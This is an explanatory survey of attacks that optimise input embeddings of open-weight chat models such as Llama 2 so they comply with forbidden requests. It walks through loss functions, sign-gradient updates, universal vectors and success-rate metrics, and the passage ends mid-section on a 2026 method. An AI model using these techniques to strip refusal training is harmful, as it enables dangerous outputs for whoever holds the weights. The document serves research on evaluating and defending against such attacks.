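# Embedding and activation attacks on open-weight language models

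## Tokens, embeddings and what access to the weights allows

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. It writes answers, essays and code by repeating that step. Developers train the chat versions of these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Embedding and activation attacks defeat that training by altering the numbers into which the model converts a request, while leaving the wording mostly unchanged.

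Such an attack needs a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so it matters most for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download and run. Llama 2, from 2023, is a good worked example because it is small and well documented, and researchers were still attacking it in 2026.

### From prompt to answer

A program called the tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The model uses the same tokenizer as the first Llama, which splits every number into single digits and spells out unknown characters as bytes (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). Common words stay whole, so the example prompt becomes five tokens.

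Each token has its own row in the embedding table. The row is a vector called the token's embedding, which in the 7-billion-parameter model is a list of 4,096 numbers. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) includes a printout of the model's structure, which shows a table of 32,000 rows by 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. The model looks up five rows and from then on works only with vectors.

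The five vectors pass through 32 layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and outputs a new vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. These intermediate vectors are the activations, which some papers call hidden states or latents. After the last layer, the language-model head, a component listed in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023), turns the vector at the final position into 32,000 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. "Paris" should get most of the probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

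The model can always pick the most likely next token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. In random drawing, a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The model can then refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

Each token of text enters the model as one of 32,000 vectors, which are the rows of the embedding table. Each vector has 4,096 numbers. Only the table lookup limits the input to these vectors, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can skip the tokenizer and the table and feed the first layer any vector of 4,096 numbers.

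### Gradient descent with the weights frozen

Training works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss, and the software moves every weight slightly in that direction. The same calculus gives a direction for every number in the input, and an embedding attack uses these directions to change the input while keeping the weights fixed.

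The usual loss is cross-entropy on a target string, a text y₁ … yₘ that the attacker wants the model to produce. For a request x and adversarial vectors e, it is

L(e) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, e, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is a sum over the target's tokens, and each term grows as the model assigns that token a lower probability. If the model gives each of the five tokens in a short target a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.5. If the first token's probability falls to 0.001, the loss rises to about 7.3, nearly all of it from that token.

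Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, reduce this loss with the update

e ← e − α · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient and α the step size. Taking only the sign means that every number moves by the same small amount, up or down. With ten adversarial vectors, one step adjusts 40,960 numbers at once. They tried five optimisers and found this one the most stable.

Soft prompts use the same technique for a harmless purpose: a short sequence of freely chosen embeddings adapts a frozen model to a task. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, write the objective as maximising the probability of the right outputs given the input and the learned embeddings. An embedding attack has the same objective, but with a forbidden output in place of the right ones.

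Gradient-based attacks on inputs originated in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a neural network get it wrong. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with discovering such examples in deep networks. More recently, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to about 95% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. They then took 20 images of one class and searched for a single noise pattern that would make a classifier assign all of them to a different, chosen class.

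Their noise had to obey a norm bound, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no single value in the image could change by more than ε. Image researchers impose such bounds so that a person still sees the same picture. Schwinn and colleagues impose none on their embeddings because they want the model's worst-case behaviour, and the resulting vectors do not correspond to any word. Nobody has to read an embedding, so the attacker has nothing to disguise. The difference is large for a defender, because a model that withstands every perturbation up to ε may still fail just beyond it.

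### Refusal training and the affirmative opening

A model that has only been pretrained on web text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse in three stages. First, annotators wrote difficult prompts with safe replies, and the model was trained on a few thousand of these examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared several replies to the same prompt, a second model was trained to predict which reply they would judge safest, and the chat model was trained to write replies that the second model scored highly. In the third stage, the model answered prompts under an instruction to be safe and responsible, and was then trained to give the same answers without the instruction.

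Touvron and colleagues show two replies to the same forbidden request. The model complied before the second stage, and afterwards it began its reply with "I cannot fulfill your request". They also had over 350 people try to break the model with typed prompts. Over several rounds, the number of successful prompts per person per hour against the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 1.8 to 0.45. This is real progress against typed attacks, but it doesn't show how the model responds to inputs that can't be typed.

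Standard safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens of a reply, according to a finding by Qi and colleagues cited in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). That paper reports a training method whose effect extends further into the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the method raised a measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe text from 3.3 to 9.0, on average across three models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) concludes that protecting the early tokens would make the safeguards harder to get around.

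Attackers usually choose a short affirmative target string, such as "Sure, here is", because it fits almost any request. Writing out a complete forbidden answer would be laborious, and the attacker may not know the answer. Schwinn and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that a model is likely to keep complying once it has begun.

The attack can still fail after the model produces the target string, because the loss covers only the opening of the reply. Some replies derailed after the target and repeated one phrase. The loss also doesn't predict every success. Gupta and colleagues, who studied text attacks on models that also accept images, found that some successful attacks produced harmful answers that did not resemble the target string.

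### Four levels of access

An attacker's options depend on how they access the model. Many companies offer their models only through an API, which lets outside software send requests to their servers.

| Access | What the attacker controls | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text through an API | The words of the prompt | Text attacks |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The prompt and a set of training examples | Text attacks, and fine-tuning attacks with whatever examples the provider accepts |
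| Downloaded weights | Inputs, activations and weights | Text, embedding, activation and fine-tuning attacks |
| Leaked weights | The same as with a download | The same, plus better text attacks on hosted models built from the leaked one |

An attacker using an API must send input through the provider's tokenizer, and the provider can also filter requests, screen training examples and close accounts. An attacker who downloads the weights faces none of these restrictions. Weights help even with text attacks, because the standard one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap. An API that accepts images partly lifts the restriction to discrete tokens, because pixel values, like embeddings, vary almost continuously, but it still gives the attacker no gradients.

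Leaked weights work exactly like downloaded ones on the attacker's machine, but a leak also puts other models at risk. Companies often fine-tune one base model into several products, and *One Leak Away* (2025) studies an attacker who has the base model and wants to attack the models fine-tuned from it. A simple classifier applied to the base model's activations can predict whether an adversarial prompt will also work on the fine-tuned versions. The attack then optimises prompts towards the activations that predict success. The resulting prompts are ordinary text, so they can be submitted through an API.

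### Why an embedding fits only one model

Two models can produce the same outputs while using different internal coordinates. Gupta and colleagues show this with a toy network whose output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of fixed coefficients. For any invertible matrix Q, a second network with representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and coefficients Qᵀw gives the same output on every input, because the matrices cancel. An attack on x therefore works equally well against both networks. But adding the same vector δ to each representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which generally differ.

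If Q is a random rotation, the second shift is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker, and its typical size shrinks as the dimension grows. For 4,096 dimensions, their formula gives an average size of about 1.2% of the original effect. As they acknowledge, real models differ by more than a rotation, so the figure only illustrates the problem.

Experiments with real models match the toy example. Wu and colleagues trained soft prompts for factual questions on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, and transferred the vectors between models unchanged. Accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 6.3%, against 41% to 52% for prompts trained on the receiving model itself. Gupta and colleagues tested attacks in the same way, optimising 80 vectors against one chat model and applying them to others with the same vector length. They mostly saw no increase in harmful output. The attacks' effects varied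 a good deal between runs even on the original model, which somewhat weakens the result.

Attacks transfer more readily between related models. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks transferred readily among thirteen variants they made by fine-tuning one small Llama 3 model. The variants' activations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found that prompts transferred fairly well between small models and the larger models used to train them. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), soft prompts for an image-and-text model transferred to another version of the model better than written descriptions of those prompts did on 18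 of 20 datasets.

Soft prompts can also be translated between unrelated models. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) trains a small network to convert one model's soft prompts into another's. Wu and colleagues do this without such a network, by locating each vector relative to tokens that both models share. Both methods produce vectors, which a text-only API does not accept.

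### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. The reported rate depends heavily on who or what judges whether an attack succeeded.

Early papers used keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It is cheap and repeatable, and gibberish passes. A judge model, the common replacement, is a second language model or a trained classifier that reads the request and the reply and gives a verdict. StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has its judge mark whether the reply refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

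(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a score of zero to both refusals and willing replies with no useful content. Souly and colleagues compared scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Keyword matching overestimated the human scores by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from the human ratings (a rank correlation of −0.39, where 1 is full agreement and −1 a complete reversal). StrongREJECT overestimated the scores by 0.01 and had a rank correlation of 0.85. Souly and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the tendency of the text attacks that best overcame refusal to also make models less competent.

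The scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tested them on three open-weight models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when scored by keywords and 2.7% when scored by a judge following StrongREJECT's criteria. For one model, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

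Judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 400 replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four other judges did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. The second study used a harder sample, which helps explain the difference. It labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right and left the replies where judging errors inflate the success rate.

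Even with a perfect judge, two papers may measure success differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and GCG 31%. The comparison used the best of 392 replies per request for the first attack but only one reply for GCG. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try succeeds at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Embedding attacks raise the same problem, since an attacker can test the vectors after every optimisation step. Against Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues report 68.5% or 100% for the same attack, depending on whether they score one reply or count any success during optimisation. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that success varies with an attack's settings, of which papers often report only a few.

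Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. If a model truly gives in at rate α, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two models that both give in half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of replies from each. Because the judge errs towards leniency on one model and strictness on the other, the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%.

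## Perturbed word embeddings in text classifiers, 2016 to 2021

Researchers perturbed word embeddings for years before anyone used the technique against a chat model. They wanted to make text classifiers more accurate, so they reported error rates rather than attack success rates. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, borrowed the idea from image recognition, where training on adversarial examples had already reduced errors on unperturbed images.

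The main test used IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a classifier must label as positive or negative. It has 25,000 labelled reviews for training, another 25,000 for testing and 50,000 without labels. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Each word's embedding had 256 numbers.

### One step of fixed length

The method joins the embeddings of all the words in a review into one long vector s. An average review has 239 words, so s has about 61,000 numbers. The aim is to find the change r, no longer than a limit ε, that most reduces the probability of the correct label y. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so Miyato and colleagues treat the log-probability as a straight-line function close to s:

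log p(y | s + r) ≈ log p(y | s) + g · r, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

Among all vectors of length ε, the one that points directly against g lowers the right-hand side most. The perturbation is therefore

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Dividing g by its own length ‖g‖₂ leaves only its direction, so r has length ε whether the gradient is steep or shallow.

At every training step, the software recomputes the perturbation r for the current weights and adds a second loss, −log p(y | s + r), to the ordinary loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels both the review and its perturbed version correctly.

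This procedure has a loophole. Suppose training multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the next layer's weights by 100. The output on ordinary reviews would stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε would matter a hundred times less. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues first normalise each embedding v:

v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance over the vocabulary, with frequent words counting for more. After normalisation, s has a length of roughly 250 for an average review. The comparison of methods used ε = 5, about 2% of that length.

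### Perturbing reviews that have no label

The formula needs the correct label, which two thirds of the IMDB training reviews lack. Virtual adversarial training replaces it with the model's own current prediction, a "virtual" label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had introduced the method on images. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the prediction, whatever the prediction is, and then trains the model to change it less. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

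KL[ p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) ]

The divergence is at its minimum when r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to choose a perturbation. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) instead approximates the divergence for small r as ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The most damaging direction is then the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, and repeatedly multiplying a random vector d by H turns it towards that eigenvector. H would have almost four billion entries for an average review, but the method doesn't need to compute H itself, because the gradient of the divergence at a tiny displacement along d is proportional to Hd. One multiplication was enough in the paper's image experiments, and the text version also uses one.

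### Results on film reviews

| Training method | Test error on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random noise on labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise on labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial together | 6.09% |

The classifier trained with virtual adversarial training misclassified about 370 fewer of the 25,000 test reviews than the baseline. Part of the gain comes from the unlabelled reviews, since random noise also helped more when Miyato and colleagues applied it to both labelled and unlabelled reviews. Replacing the noise with adversarial perturbations cut the error by a further 1.0 percentage point with labelled reviews only, and by 0.9 points with both kinds.

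Random noise is a weak attack because a random direction in a space of 61,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. On average, only about 0.3% of its length lies along the gradient. The same geometry limits how well embeddings transfer between unrelated models.

The training also changed the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because both words can describe the same nouns and the network had first learned to predict text. "Bad" dropped to 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training, so a small change to the embedding could no longer turn praise into criticism.

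On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of much shorter film reviews with fewer than 10,000 labelled training examples, virtual adversarial training instead raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on millions of unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on the labelled ones, making the model's predictions more stable but less accurate.

### Why they did not call it an attack

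Earlier work on images had presented adversarial training both as a defence and as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. Miyato and colleagues presented it only as a regulariser, because the perturbed embedding matches no word, so nobody could type it, and because they presumed that an attacker would have no access to the embedding layer.

The first reason depends on the second. An attacker who can feed vectors to the model directly has no need for a matching word.

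Adversarial training uses only labelled examples, and classifiers trained this way eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbed embeddings. The resistance they gained on training reviews carried over less and less to the test reviews. It carried over better with virtual adversarial training, which had three times as many reviews to learn from.

### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

Three later methods applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, which were then among the strongest models for language understanding. All three have a nested objective. An inner optimisation finds a harmful perturbation δ of the embeddings X, and an outer one adjusts the weights θ to withstand it:

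min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ; θ), y) ]

The later methods for training chat models against embedding attacks have the same structure. Miyato's single step solves the inner problem only approximately. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several smaller steps and moves δ back inside the limit whenever it exceeds it. Each extra step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, but the same pass also yields the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps and updates the weights once, so the model in effect trains on several perturbed copies of each example. It also does not normalise the embeddings. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of the smaller BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4.

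That gain was surprising given earlier results on images. Zhu and colleagues note that adversarial training had lowered accuracy on unaltered images by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) returns to a single step and the label-free objective. It measures the change in prediction as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. No number in an embedding may move by more than 0.00001. A second component penalises each weight update for changing the model's predictions too much. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, SMART raised the smaller BERT model's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%.

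The perturbation accounts for only part of that figure. When Jiang and colleagues removed it and kept the penalty on updates, RTE accuracy was still 70.8%, a difference of about one example in the 277-example development set. The perturbation mattered more on MNLI, a much larger test of the same kind. Accuracy there rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with the full method, but only to 84.8% without the perturbation.

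Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the procedure from fine-tuning into pretraining and called it ALUM. BERT learns by filling in masked words, and often several words would fit a gap equally well. The label-free objective suits this task because it doesn't require the original word. ALUM takes one inner step, drops SMART's penalty on updates and starts only after a period of ordinary training. Each training step takes about one and a half times as long as usual. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult inference questions, ALUM improved the larger RoBERTa model from 49.7% to 57.0%. This was no better than SMART, which had reached 57.1% with the same model and fine-tuning data but no additional pretraining.

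It is hard to tell how much these methods protect against an actual attacker. Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding adversary as "strictly stronger" than a text-based one, since it can make changes that no choice of words produces. The limit ε removes much of that advantage. If swapping one word for another moves an embedding farther than ε, the text attacker can make a change that the embedding adversary cannot. SMART's limit of 0.00001 is almost certainly far smaller than the distance between any two words. Liu and colleagues mention a text attack that cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%, but they tested ALUM's robustness on fixed sets of hard questions rather than by attacking the trained model.

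### Steering a frozen model with learned vectors

Unlike the methods so far, which use embeddings to change the weights, prompt tuning keeps the weights fixed and learns only a soft prompt. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a soft prompt before the input to T5, a family of Google models that take text as input and generate an answer, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*.

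They compared soft prompts with fine-tuning every weight on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Soft prompts did clearly worse on small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, likewise reports that the two become comparable at about 10 billion.

Five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 20,480 numbers in all, were enough to steer a model with 11 billion weights. Even a single vector gave strong results on that model, but one was usually too few for smaller models.

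T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, with every answer beginning with a special marker. Lester and colleagues expected this tendency to be hard to override through a prompt alone, so for most experiments they first trained T5 further on ordinary text. When they skipped that step, several mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer, but the largest model still performed well. This result bears directly on later attacks because standard safety training also concentrates its effect in the first tokens of a reply. It was early evidence that optimised vectors can override a trained opening in a large model without any change to its weights.

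Lester and colleagues gave their T5 models the text prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, and the models performed far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size. Nobody had searched for the best wording for T5, so the comparison does not show how well T5 could have done with better text prompts.

The learned vectors were only partly readable. The vocabulary words closest to a given vector often formed a tight group, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", a pattern that random vectors did not show. But the nearest words made little sense when read in order. A related method, prefix tuning, learns vectors at every layer as well as at the input, which makes it the harmless counterpart of an attack on activations.

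### When the attacker has the weights

BERT, RoBERTa and T5 were free to download, so anyone could have fed them arbitrary vectors from the start, but there was little to gain from it. Perturbing the embeddings in a private copy of a review classifier only produces a wrong label on the attacker's own computer. To fool the copy that a website runs, the attacker still has to submit text. An attacker using a chat model wants the reply itself, which a private copy can produce.

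Embedding attacks became a practical concern once people could download capable chat models. Schwinn and colleagues observe that most earlier attacks on language models worked with tokens because people mainly reached the models through APIs that accept only text. But by mid-January 2024, the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for chat models. Someone who wants to spread dangerous information or influence an election can run an open-weight model on consumer hardware.

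Schwinn and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker with full access to weights and activations, and tested models including the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. They also dropped ε, the limit on perturbation size in Miyato's single-step method.

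## Optimising input embeddings to make chat models comply

Schwinn and colleagues first tried the attack in 2023, in one section of a paper mainly about how researchers test defences. They adjusted a prompt's embeddings until the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began its reply with a chosen affirmative opening. Judged only by how the replies began, the attack succeeded on every request in their test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes.

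*Soft Prompt Threats* also examined the text that followed the opening. Its February 2024 preprint and the conference version from later that year differ in their models, requests and scoring methods.

### Individual and universal attacks

The 2024 attack leaves the request's embeddings unchanged and appends new vectors after them. Schwinn and colleagues worried that changing the request would overfit the attack to the target string and spoil the rest of the reply. They tried 1, 5 and 20 new vectors, each initialised as the embedding of an exclamation mark.

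At each step, the attack appends the adversarial vectors e to the request's vectors eⁱ and computes the cross-entropy loss L(F(eⁱ ‖ e), yᵢ) on the target yᵢ, where F is the frozen model and ‖ joins the two sequences. It then updates all the adversarial vectors at once using the sign of the gradient, e ← e − α · sign(∇L). In the 2023 experiments, the attack also worked without the sign function but needed about ten times as many steps. The vectors have no size limit, but with a step size α of 0.001, the 200 steps of an individual attack can change each number in them by at most 0.2.

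An individual attack optimises a fresh set of vectors for each request:

min over e of L(F(eⁱ ‖ e), yᵢ)

A universal attack looks for one set that lowers the average loss over N requests:

min over e of (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(eⁱ ‖ e), yᵢ)

The universal vectors can't depend on the wording of any one request. If they also work on requests outside the N used to optimise them, an attacker can compute them once and append them to any request.

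### Results on four models

The preprint covers four models of about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 and Vicuna are chat models, and LlamaGuard screens other models' inputs and outputs. The Mistral model was the base version, without chat training, so success against it is weak evidence about safety training.

The requests came from the harmful-behaviours set, now usually called AdvBench. It has 520 short instructions of the form "Write a guide to [forbidden activity]", each paired with an affirmative target. Schwinn and colleagues scored replies by keyword matching.

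They let the model reply after every tenth of the 200 steps, which gave 20 replies per request, and reported two rates for individual attacks. The first uses only the reply from the first step at which the model produced the target. The second, the cumulative success rate, counts a request if any of its replies succeeds:

CU = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ

Here n is the number of requests, and δᵢ is 1 if at least one reply to request i succeeds and 0 otherwise.

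With the best number of vectors for each model, individual attacks reached a cumulative rate of 99.4% on Vicuna and 100% on the other three. An attack needed only nine steps on average to produce an affirmative response. Llama 2 was the hardest of the four to break:

| Attack on Llama 2 | Replies counted | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | First affirmative reply | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
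| Individual | Any reply | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Universal, same requests | Reply to the final vectors | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Universal, same requests | Any reply | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Universal, unseen requests | Reply to the final vectors | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |
| Universal, unseen requests | Any reply | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% |

For the last two rows, Schwinn and colleagues optimised the vectors on a quarter of the requests and tested them on the rest. The cumulative rate on the unseen requests was at least 97.7% for all four models. A universal attack therefore seems to act on refusal in general, at least for requests as similar in form as these.

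All of these rates may overstate the effect of the adversarial vectors. According to the preprint's appendix, the model wrote its 100 scored tokens after the request, the vectors and the target string. The target string is a compliant opening, so some of the success may be due to it. The preprint has no test with the opening alone.

The conference version took its requests from HarmBench, a newer benchmark, and replaced keyword matching with that benchmark's judge model. Schwinn and colleagues again report a cumulative rate of 100% for individual attacks on every model, including a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Attacks on the smaller models took about 1.2 seconds on average. For Llama 2, universal vectors optimised on half of the requests succeeded on 91.6% of the other half. Keyword matching therefore doesn't fully explain the near-total success reported in the preprint, although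 the new scores still count the best of 20 replies.

### One reply or any of twenty

The same attack on Llama 2 scores 68.5% when only the first affirmative reply counts and 100% on the cumulative rate. The vectors keep changing during the optimisation, so the model's reply changes from one check to the next, and the cumulative rate counts a request as a success if any of the 20 replies succeeds. The metric matters much less for the other three models, where the first affirmative reply already succeeded on 93% to 98% of requests.

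The 20 replies are far from independent tries. If each had a separate 53.8% chance of success, as the single-vector figure for Llama 2 might suggest, the attack would succeed at least once on practically every request, but it failed all 20 times on 10.6% of them, or about 55 of the 520. For some requests, a single vector failed throughout the optimisation and additional vectors succeeded.

Schwinn and colleagues introduced the cumulative rate mainly for unlearning, arguing that a model should not reveal deleted information even once in many attempts. They apply the same standard to harmful replies. This standard suits an attacker who runs a private copy of the model and can read 20 replies and keep the useful one. The cumulative rate doesn't measure how often a given reply would be harmful, or how reliable a particular set of vectors is.

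A high cumulative rate also needs a baseline, because a model can give a harmful reply without any attack if it is sampled repeatedly. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled many replies to each of 100 HarmBench requests. An unattacked Llama 3.1 model gave at least one harmful reply in 50 samples for 46% of requests, while a single reply after 250 steps of the text attack GCG was harmful for only 37%. Schwinn and colleagues give no such baseline for harmful requests, so their figures don't separate the effect of the vectors from the effect of trying 20 times.

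The number of replies per request can reverse a comparison between models. With one reply, GCG's success rate was 20% against Google's small Gemma 3 model and 37% against Llama 3.1. With 50 replies, it was 87% against Gemma and 79% against Llama.

Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If a scorer wrongly counts 5% of failed replies as successes, independently of one another, then over 20 replies it would count at least one success for 64% of the requests that the attack never broke. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in text attacks that sample many replies, and it recommends counting a request as broken only after several successes. It also suggests multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful, and testing on requests that judges score more consistently. It did not test embedding attacks, but a cumulative success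 rate based on keywords is open to the same error.

### Fluency, toxicity and overfitting

Vectors that match no word might be expected to produce garbled text. Schwinn and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a reply of m tokens r₁ … rₘ it is

exp(−(1/m) Σₖ log p(rₖ | r₁ … rₖ₋₁))

Fluent text usually has low perplexity, and random words have high perplexity. For every model, replies had lower perplexity under attack than without it, most clearly for Mistral. (Many of the plotted values are below 1, which is impossible under this formula, so they are probably logarithms.) The lower perplexity rules out widespread gibberish, but it doesn't show that the replies were good. Repeated phrases are also easy to predict, and repetition was the fault Schwinn and colleagues had noticed in 2023.

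Schwinn and colleagues also ran the replies through toxic-bert, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for toxic language. The attack raised the ratings significantly for Llama 2, LlamaGuard and Mistral, but not for Vicuna, even though the attack's cumulative success rate on Vicuna never fell below 97.7%. The classifier mainly recognises explicit language, and the researchers say it often missed subtler material. A calmly worded set of dangerous instructions could therefore get a low rating.

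A universal attack on Llama 2 produced more toxic replies at low loss than at high loss. This suggests that the affirmative target is a reasonable proxy for what the attacker wants, although the comparison uses the number of toxic replies, not their share.

Lowering the loss further does not always help. In every setting, the final universal vectors did worse than those from earlier in the optimisation. Schwinn and colleagues treat this as overfitting, in which the vectors get better at producing the target string but worse at producing a useful continuation. Using more vectors also makes overfitting easier. On Vicuna, the final universal vectors succeeded on 87.1% of requests with five vectors and 71.2% with 20. The same pattern appeared in attacks on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, where larger perturbations came with higher perplexity and fewer correct answers.

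Schwinn and colleagues found, surprisingly, that universal attacks on Llama 2 with 5 or 20 vectors had a slightly higher cumulative success rate on unseen requests when optimised on a quarter of the set instead of half. They suspect that less data meant fewer steps and so less overfitting. The results for the final vectors only partly fit this explanation. When the training set shrank, their success rate rose from 67.3% to 89.0% with five vectors but fell from 79.6% to 66.9% with 20.

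### Whether the answers are correct

Neither version of *Soft Prompt Threats* checks whether the harmful answers are true. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they did not test whether the affirmative target makes models hallucinate more. The loss covers only the opening words of the answer, so minimising it gives no reason to expect the rest to be accurate.

Beyer and colleagues found a similar limit in text attacks. As GCG ran against Llama 3.1, the model refused less often, but its compliant replies did not become more harmful. They could not explain why a variant that optimises for a judge's verdict instead of an affirmative target gave very similar results. If embedding attacks work the same way, they make the model answer more often without improving the answers it can give.

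Correctness is hard to test with dangerous questions, because few people can safely verify the answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions whose answers they already knew, such as mathematics problems, and then tried eight attacks. All eight made the models answer the mathematics problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss they call the jailbreak tax.

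The tax is much smaller for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured it for 28 attacks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost almost nothing under nearly all the attacks when it reasoned at maximum effort. Safety assessments should therefore not assume that a jailbroken model gives poor answers. These results don't establish the tax for an embedding attack on a small open-weight model, but they make it risky to assume that the tax will remain high as open-weight models improve.

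### Changing the prompt's own vectors

In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) introduced Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO), which appends nothing and changes the embeddings of the prompt itself, an approach *Soft Prompt Threats* had avoided. The 2023 experiments had already added perturbations to a prompt's own vectors, although Li, Fung and colleagues present this as a gap in earlier work. The new parts are a penalty that keeps the vectors near their starting point, a schedule of repeated attempts and a test of whether the request's meaning survives.

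If E₀ contains the prompt's original embeddings and E the altered ones, PEO minimises

L(E) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | E, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ‖E − E₀‖²

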